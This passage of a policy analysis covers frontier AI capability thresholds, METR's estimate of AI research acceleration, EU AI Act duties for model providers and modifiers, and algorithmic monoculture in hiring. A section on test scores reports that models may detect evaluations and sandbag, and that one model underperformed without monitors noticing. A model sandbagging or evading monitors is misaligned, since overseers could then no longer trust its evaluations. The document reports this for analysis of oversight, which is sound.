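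Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial takes a year and a company releases a model every four months, the results apply to a model three releases old.

The safeguards included filters on both questions and answers, and Anthropic found that it could apply them at a reasonable cost, so the precaution is easy to defend even on ambiguous evidence. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but its own uncertainty weakened that case, and the evidence was not strong enough to convince others to restrict their products.

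### Astra and the Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability is more concrete. A model meets it in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

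OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met this threshold. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion or decision | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out the Critical level | Pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security rules |
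| 18 August | It needs to revise the Preparedness Framework | Discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | New security requirements are in place | Restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Plans to limit access to the most advanced hacking abilities |
| 3 September | Safeguards are sufficient | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

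The evidence was much stronger than in the ASL-3 case. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

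Testers can measure hacking on real software, so a success demonstrates the dangerous ability itself. Nobody could responsibly test a biological threshold the same way, by letting a novice make a weapon. Even the hacking threshold required judgement. The expert tests that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system, and the company had to decide whether its evidence as a whole showed an ability to attack "many" systems.

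OpenAI recognised the ability before release, but its framework requires safeguards at the Critical level during development, and staff were already training and testing the model by 7 August. A serious security incident had occurred during OpenAI's internal testing of another model, before any release. Constantin reports that the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown in training to both the incident and Astra's results, so the pauses don't show what the threshold would have achieved alone.

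OpenAI responded partly by relying less on the threshold. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. The monitoring will therefore apply even if a test underestimates the next model. It takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it covers. The company also plans to revise its framework to cover safeguards in training and deployment together.

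Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. In tests that tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model add protection. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement, which gave outsiders little time to check its hacking ability or its safeguards.

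### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research, because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Under Anthropic's policy, there are two ways to meet it. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

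1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is faster: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
2. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, training compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective:

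normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) instead of threefold. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one year, because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and extends it to researchers' work. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, so tripling the rate of progress takes about nine times as much labour.

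Under the same model, a company cannot measure how much AI speeds up overall progress just by asking its staff how much it helps them. If AI doubled researchers' output, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). With compute growing as before, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, far short of the threshold.

### METR's measurement

The evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare the rate of progress since October 2025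 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

We cannot tell from these figures whether progress has doubled. In the policy's example, progress at 1.5 times the normal rate would mean 27-fold growth in a year, and 2.8 times would mean about 470-fold. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

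The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, seemingly because of reasoning models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress without any automation of research, and a benchmark trend doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

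Anthropic's August risk report had given a slightly lower estimate of the acceleration, at less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded in November that it had been.

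### Meeting a threshold by expectation

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned share sale, bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerns a trend rather than that one model.

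Zinner defends using expectations because benchmarks lag behind research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every three months and its research doubles in speed on 1 January. The first result that reflects the change arrives in spring, and establishing a convincing trend takes several more. Anthropic has acknowledged that it recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

Waiting for observations would have delayed the safeguards, but outsiders cannot check a forecast as easily as an observation. As Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the models behind the forecast or give a size or date for the expected speed-up. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

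Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. Under its policy, it plans at this stage to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. These plans suit an early warning because most of them would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong.

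### Why test scores mislead

Test results usually give a lower bound on what a model can do. Passing a test shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have passed with better instructions, more time or different tools.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence than they seem that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 4 per cent chance of failing 30 independent attempts in a row (0.9³⁰), so testers could wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. A criminal who could make 50 attempts would have a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one success. The criminal would also need to recognise the success, which is easy for software that either works or doesn't, but much harder for advice about a virus.

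Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. These results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it sandbags of its own accord. But they weaken the case for ruling out an ability because of a low score, since monitoring the model's reasoning would not reliably reveal sandbagging.

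A test can also overstate a model's capability if the model saw the answers in training, as OpenAI feared had happened when Astra got a perfect score. A new test solves this only for a while, so companies have to keep replacing their tests.

Tests also saturate when models reach the top of the scale. If two models both score 100 per cent, the test can't show how much better one is than the other. Anthropic's quick biology tests had this problem, and passing them no longer separated a knowledgeable model from a dangerous one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

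Harder tasks extend the range of ability that tests can measure, but they take longer to build, and testers need skilled people to attempt them for comparison. Testers may also have less time as new models arrive faster. Testing a model early in its training only partly helps, because abilities could change suddenly as models grow, according to Anthropic's risk report.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

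When tests can't establish that a model is dangerous, a company can still act on the possibility, just as a water company that can't rule out contamination tells customers to boil their water while it waits for laboratory results. OpenAI took this kind of precaution on 7 August, as Anthropic had in May 2025, and later evidence confirmed OpenAI's suspicion.

The standard errs towards caution, which makes sense if missing a dangerous model does much more harm than putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. If it does 20 times as much harm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A company that waited until danger was more likely than not would add them far too late.

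As models reach the top scores on existing tests, companies become less able to rule out dangerous capability, and the standard may eventually cover every new model. That is acceptable if the standard only triggers a filter on certain questions. The standard is a poor basis for banning release, because a harmless model could stay off the market for years for lack of a way to prove it harmless.

The standard also lets the developer choose when it applies. OpenAI's August announcement gives no probability above which the company "cannot rule out" that a model meets the threshold. If one company set that probability at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, only the first would apply the standard to a model with a 10 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. A company that wanted more time could also run another month of tests and say that it was still gathering evidence.

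Anthropic's research threshold shows how much the choice of standard can matter. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. If plausibility had been enough, the threshold would have applied almost four months before Anthropic announced that its models had crossed it. Anthropic did not break its policy by waiting, because the policy requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling, and most of the researchers involved doubted that one had occurred by July. However, Anthropic itself decided when its expectations were strong enough to trigger the safeguards it had to carry out.

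A law could reduce this discretion by fixing the dates of assessments and the level of doubt that triggers a duty. For example, a developer might have to assess its strongest internal model every three months and apply safeguards unless an outside reviewer agreed that the chance of the model having a dangerous capability was below 5 per cent. The reviewer's estimate would still involve judgement, but the developer could no longer decide alone when to assess the model.

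### Outside tests and forecasts that can fail

Outside review has already exposed weak evidence about dangerous capability. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In a review published that May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

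METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Judging by the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A regulator can hardly depend on such confirmation, because it comes too late if the model turns out to be dangerous.

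Outsiders also need access to unreleased models or to data about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could think the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump, but Anthropic's internal models made the acceleration visible.

The terms of access affect what the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. In the study of AI research, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that it had seen stronger evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement. A government reviewer bound by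 confidentiality could examine such evidence without revealing it to other developers.

A second check, comparing forecasts with later estimates, suggests that informed people can underestimate an acceleration in AI progress while it is happening. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, while METR's main estimate was 1.9. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 in the weeks before METR's report. These numbers don't all measure quite the same thing.

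A company could make its expectations checkable by recording, before each training run, the probability that the model will cross each threshold. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the model crosses, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64. A single score may be luck, but twenty would show whether a company regularly underestimates its models.

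Companies that consider their forecasts commercially sensitive could deposit them with an auditor and reveal them after release. Someone other than the developer would also have to judge the results, using tests fixed in advance. Otherwise, a company could protect its record by interpreting the threshold generously.

Even good forecasts would not settle every dispute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, describes significant disagreement about what measurements of AI research ability imply. Some people expect enormous economic effects, while others doubt them. But a record of forecasts would help show how much warning tests give. If models that companies had rated as safe repeatedly proved dangerous, regulators would have grounds to require safeguards at lower scores.

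## One model in many applications: who owes what

Thousands of companies may build products on one general-purpose model, and its developer can't foresee all of them. The developer can test whether the model could break into a computer network, but not how it will treat every job applicant it ranks. The companies know what their products are for, but they usually can't examine how the developer trained the model, and few could afford to retrain it.

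Some tests need to happen only once. If a laboratory has 5,000 business customers, it would be pointless for each of them to check whether the model can help someone make a virus. Each employer that uses the model for hiring, however, needs to run its own tests. The laboratory could try the model on sample CVs, but a hospital looking for nurses and a quarry looking for drivers receive different applications, and only they know whom they rejected.

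Suppose a laboratory trains a model called Heron, with 400 billion parameters, on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Heron has four applications:

- A software firm builds a product on it that ranks job applicants, and employers buy the product.
- A retailer uses it to answer shop customers.
- A hospital uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency.
- The laboratory's own engineers use it to write code, including code for the next model.

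Two other customers retrain Heron for their own purposes, one with 10²⁴ operations and the other with 2 × 10²⁵.

### What the laboratory must tell its customers

In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. One describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and authorities can ask to see it. The other is for companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties, though the provider may protect its trade secrets.

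The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, number of parameters, maximum input and output sizes, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results or error rates. The software firm could therefore learn that Heron has 400 billion parameters without learning whether it marks down applicants with foreign degrees. The firm could fairly argue that nobody has a good understanding of a model's limitations without such facts, but the laboratory may never have tested for this.

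Providers of open models don't have to prepare either set unless the model is in the systemic-risk class, as Heron is. A firm that builds on a smaller open model can examine the parameters itself, but billions of numbers are hard to interpret without an explanation.

When the finished product is high-risk, its provider and suppliers must also agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. The Act exempts suppliers of free open-source tools from this duty, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models. A firm that downloads such a model would probably struggle to get its maker to sign an agreement.

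### When a customer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a customer can take on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

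The third matters most for a model like Heron. Suppose the retailer's shop assistant runs on a product sold only for answering customers, and a manager pastes 60 CVs into it and asks for the best five. The retailer could become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Its duties, which legislators designed for software makers rather than retailers, would include technical documentation and a formal assessment.

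The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it normally has to help the new provider. The 2026 Omnibus spelled out that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

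This exception is reasonable for the seller, since a company that forbids using its product for recruitment can't be expected to have evidence that the product recruits fairly. But it is awkward for the retailer, because a customer that ignores the instructions probably understands the product least, yet must take on the provider's duties without the provider's help. The laboratory must still supply its documents about the model, but these need not describe how the shop assistant works.

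If the laboratory is outside Europe and clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, but the software firm sells its ranking product there anyway, the European Commission (2025) would treat the firm as the provider of both the model and the product. The firm would then have to document how the model was trained, even though it has never been able to inspect it.

Customers who remain deployers also have duties. From December 2027, certain deployers must complete a fundamental rights assessment before using a high-risk system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A public hospital would probably need to complete the assessment for its patient-sorting system, but a private employer using the ranking product would not.

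### Retraining and the one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer an answer.

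In principle, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. For Heron, this threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

| | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
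| Compute for retraining | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of Heron's original compute | 2.5% | 50% |
| Provider of a new model in the EU? | No | Yes, with systemic risk |
| Original and retraining compute together | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Above the American line of 10²⁶? | No | No |

The second customer takes on the duties for models with systemic risk, though its documents on training and copyright only need to cover the modification. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the risks, which is a good reason to make the customer test the result.

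The Commission chose a fraction so that modifiers of large and small models would face equal treatment. The formula for training compute shows why this works. If the modifier retrains all of the parameters:

retraining compute ÷ original compute = (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so in this case the rule depends on the amount of training data. A modifier becomes Heron's provider if it trains on more than about 5.6 trillion tokens. A shop's catalogue, returns policy and all the emails it has received would fall far short of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

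A customer may not know how much compute the laboratory used to train a model, because Annex XII doesn't require the laboratory to disclose it, or the number of training tokens from which a customer could work it out. If the customer can't estimate the compute either, the Commission sets the cutoff for a provider's duties at a third of a legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the cutoff based on Heron's actual training compute. A customer that retrained Heron with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore take on a provider's duties if the laboratory withheld the figure and the customer couldn't estimate it, but not if the customer knew it.

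Duties also depend on who retrains the model. If the laboratory spent another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on Heron, the Commission would count the result as the same model, and the laboratory's existing duties would continue. Many customers retrain a model through the laboratory's online service and never hold the parameters. The Commission would then decide case by case who had modified the model, and control over the parameters may be an important factor.

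The rule's weakness is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing before the guidelines, estimated that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it uses 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They wanted American regulators to count fine-tuning above 15 per cent towards a model's total compute. Their proposal concerned a different legal question, but their estimate suggests that a modifier could measurably change a model using well under a third of the original compute. On narrow tasks, the models in their charts gained much more from fine-tuning that used less than a tenth of the original compute.

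Safety training is a bigger worry than general performance. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This usually takes a small share of the total compute, so a modifier might need little compute to undo it. If the first customer used its 10²⁴ operations to remove Heron's refusals, the one-third rule would not make the customer a provider. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but a modifier that had relied on the figure would have grounds for complaint.

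California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used a fixed number instead. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A fixed number is easier to apply because the modifier only has to know its own compute. But 3 × 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the compute used to train one large model and perhaps a hundredth of that used to train another, and removing refusals from either model would take far less compute than the threshold.

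Even light retraining can matter under the separate rule on high-risk systems. An employer that uses 10²⁴ operations to retrain the applicant-ranking product on its own past hiring decisions doesn't become the provider of a new model. But it could become the provider of the ranking system if the software firm's original assessment didn't foresee the change and the product may no longer meet the high-risk requirements as a result. This doesn't depend on how much compute the employer used, and it shouldn't, because a few thousand biased hiring decisions are enough to make the rankings biased.

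### Products with no single purpose

Customers can often use a general-purpose product for something high-risk without retraining it. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission starts from how the provider presents the product. If the provider describes it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will assume that the product's intended purpose includes them, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

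On this reading, an office assistant advertised for "any task" is a high-risk system, because one of those tasks is sorting CVs. The high-risk category would cover far too many systems if many sellers failed to exclude such uses. Most will probably write an exclusion and repeat it in their manuals and advertisements, as the draft calls for.

The exclusion takes the seller out of the high-risk class, and it can also remove the seller's duty to help a customer who changes the product's purpose. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they let the seller of a general-purpose product shift the whole burden of a foreseeable use onto whoever uses it that way.

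This has some merit, since the customer decides to rank the CVs. But a seller with millions of users will know that some of them rank CVs, and could make the product decline the request or at least display a warning. Under the draft, the seller has little reason to do either once its paperwork is consistent.

AI agents make it harder to determine who the provider is, because the draft allows connected systems to be assessed as one. According to Enzai, a component that would be exempt by itself can lose its exemption if the connected systems together influence key aspects of the decision.

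That works well when one company sells the whole arrangement. But suppose the hospital buys a record summariser from one firm, a symptom checker from a second and a scheduling agent from a third, then connects them so that the scheduler calls patients in order of urgency. Together the three products sort patients, though none of the firms sold a sorting system. The hospital is the obvious candidate for provider because it connected them, but it has the least access to information about how the agents work. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will have to deal with cases like this.

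### Who supervises

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. The office already had sole responsibility for supervising the models themselves.

If the laboratory sold its own applicant-ranking product, the AI Office would therefore supervise both Heron and the product. If the independent software firm sells the product, the AI Office supervises Heron and a national authority supervises the product. National authorities supervise the employers in either case.

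The advantage is that one office can trace a fault from a product back to its model. A national authority that suspects a problem with the laboratory's own product can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long wait for an applicant, though probably not for a regulator.

The exceptions cover areas where national authorities already have expertise. These authorities remain responsible for systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices, or to critical infrastructure, and for certain systems supplied by police forces and banks. If the hospital's patient-sorting system is a medical device, a national authority will supervise it even if the laboratory makes it.

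### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado divides the work more simply, with the developer documenting the product and the deployer dealing with the people affected. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the developer must also explain how a person should review the output, give deployers what they need for their own disclosures and tell them about material changes.

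In the ranking example, the software firm is the developer and the employer is the deployer. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for the product's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The employer would struggle to answer without the firm's documents. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, so an employer that failed to send 199 explanations could owe nearly $4 million if each counted as a separate violation. It would normally have 60 days to fix the violations before facing penalties.

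The laboratory's position is less certain. The law covers companies that build, sell or license technology that materially influences important decisions. Heron influences such decisions only after the software firm has turned it into a ranking product, so the laboratory could argue that the firm is the only developer. The firm would then have to document the limitations of a model it did not train, and Colorado has no equivalent of the EU's Article 53 to help it.

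### One assessment, many customers

In company frameworks, by contrast, the developer writes its own rules and passes some of them on by contract. Anthropic suggests that a single risk analysis could cover a broad category of models, with no new analysis for each release. It gives ordinary users the model with filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, while trusted users can get exemptions.

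For Heron, this would mean that the developer assesses once how much the model helps with weapons, whichever shop or hospital uses it. A vaccine laboratory might get an exemption from the filter, but a garden-furniture retailer wouldn't need one. This division of labour works well for rare, catastrophic misuse because the developer has the expertise to run the test and can check a few hundred trusted customers more easily than several million ordinary ones.

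Anthropic's framework covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its Usage Policy and other research. A laboratory's usage policy could forbid ranking job applicants, or allow it only with human review. Enforcement depends on what the laboratory can see. It might recognise a request to rank 60 CVs if the request passes through its own servers, but it won't know whether the recruiter read the CVs afterwards, and it won't see the request at all if the customer runs a downloaded copy of the model.

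The internal coding is the one application of Heron that might meet a threshold like Anthropic's for systems that people rely on heavily.

### The four applications under every test

| Application | Technique: EU definition of AI | Capability: EU compute line | Use: EU high-risk list | Effect: Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Met | Laboratory | Software firm and employer | Software firm and employer |
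| Answering shop customers | Met, and customers must know they are dealing with AI | Laboratory | Nobody | Nobody |
| Sorting emergency patients | Met | Laboratory | The system's provider and the hospital | Hospital, usually with only light duties |
| Writing code at the laboratory | Met | Laboratory | Nobody | Nobody |

The capability column is the same in every row because it concerns Heron rather than its uses. It would be empty under the laws of California, New York and Illinois because Heron falls below their threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If an American laboratory with no European customers used Heron to write most of its next model's code, it would therefore have no duties under the four kinds of law in the example, and the laboratory's own framework would be the only check.

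In Europe, the laboratory's duties cover the internal coding partly because it also sells Heron. If it kept Heron entirely in-house, it could argue that the Act's exclusion for purely internal models applied.

The shop assistant is the mildest application, but it might still tell a customer to combine two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. Colorado's law excludes customer service triage, and the EU's list doesn't include shops. The laboratory's tests for catastrophic risk wouldn't cover this mistake either. The customer could still get compensation through product liability. This seems tolerable, because covering every shop assistant would burden thousands of retailers to prevent a rare error that the software's supplier could fix for all of them.

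Ranking applicants triggers the most duties, but they overlap less than they appear to in the table because each party does a different job. The laboratory tests Heron for dangers such as hacking, the software firm tests whether the ranking is accurate and fair, and the employer tells the applicant what happened.

Real duplication is more likely with retraining. The second customer has to evaluate its retrained model for weapons risks, although the laboratory has already tested the original. Some repetition is justified because 50% more training could change the result, but the customer could save a good deal of work if the laboratory shared its tests. The hospital's system raises a different duplication problem because it could be high-risk both as a medical device and as a listed use. The Omnibus addresses this by having the provider follow the assessment procedure for medical devices.

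### When everyone uses the same model

Each of these rules covers a single model, product or deployer, and none directly addresses what happens to a person who encounters the same model several times. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same system.

Suppose a group of qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same ranking and make identical mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10.

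| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People rejected at least once | About 4,100 | 1,000 |
| People rejected by all five | Fewer than 1 | 1,000 |

Each employer's error rate is the same in both columns, and so is the total number of mistakes. An auditor who examined any one employer would see no difference between the columns. But in the second column, the mistakes all fall on the same thousand people, who have no other employer to try.

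Monoculture can also leave employers with worse staff overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any one human reviewer and nothing unexpected goes wrong. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), a mathematical study of firms that choose between their own human reviewers and a shared algorithm.

For example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. They take turns choosing, and each is equally likely to go first. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, multiplying its probability by 0.5 for a human reviewer and by 0.46 for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

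| | Separate human reviewers | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking puts the best candidate first | 57% | 60% |
| Neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.7% |

When both firms use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the same assessment of anyone the first passed over, rather than the fresh one a separate reviewer would give. If the candidates are evenly spaced in quality, each firm still does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, although together they would hire slightly better people if both gave it up.

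The effect in this example is small, and an accurate enough algorithm would outweigh it. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg also found advantages for applicants in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024). In their model of a large market, monoculture leads firms to choose less suitable people, but more applicants get their first choice, and those who can send dozens of applications have less of an advantage over those who can't. Monoculture therefore harms the people the shared system misjudges, but not applicants in general.

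### Measuring shared failure

Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues proposed a way to measure the problem in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divide the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people independently, all three would be expected to fail 0.1 per cent. If all three actually fail 2 per cent, the ratio is 20.

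In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended heavily on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. In Heron's case, this suggests that both the software firm and the laboratory can influence how often systems fail the same people.

A later paper by Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. For some people, every available system failed. When a company improved its system, the improvement rarely helped these people and mostly helped those whom a competitor already served correctly. The tasks included recognising emotions and spoken commands but not hiring, where the size of the effect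 may differ. The pattern is still worrying because improving individual products may not solve the problem.

Buying from different laboratories may not solve it either. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

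Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Laboratories have since replaced most of the models in both studies. If the trend has continued, an employer that avoids Heron to be different may get much the same shortlist from Heron's rival.

### Who could notice, and who could prevent it

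An effect test is the obvious way to detect a failure shared across applications of one model, but laws like Colorado's apply it to one decision at a time. A person rejected by five employers that use the same model gets five accurate explanations. Only the applicant has all five, and one person's rejections aren't enough to establish a shared failure. The impact assessments that Colorado abandoned would also have missed the problem, because each employer would have assessed only its own hiring.

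The EU's use test reaches further, since the software firm must test its ranking product for every employer that buys it. The firm could find that the product undervalues, say, people who spent years caring for a relative. But it would not know about applicants whom a competitor's product rejected for the same reason.

Capability tests are rightly applied to Heron, since all the products share it, but they are mostly designed to detect the wrong danger. The Act's definition of systemic risk is more promising. It includes effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which fits the case of five employers rejecting the same person fairly well. However, it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A laboratory could argue that much weaker models also misjudge CVs, and that the shared failure comes from Heron's wide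 use rather than its capabilities.

The Commission does consider popularity when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute line. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This effect test addresses the risk of shared failure better than a count of operations does. It would work better if it measured a model's share of a particular market, because a failure in a model used by 50 employers that together hire most of a region's nurses would matter more than one in a model that 10,000 florists use to write advertisements.

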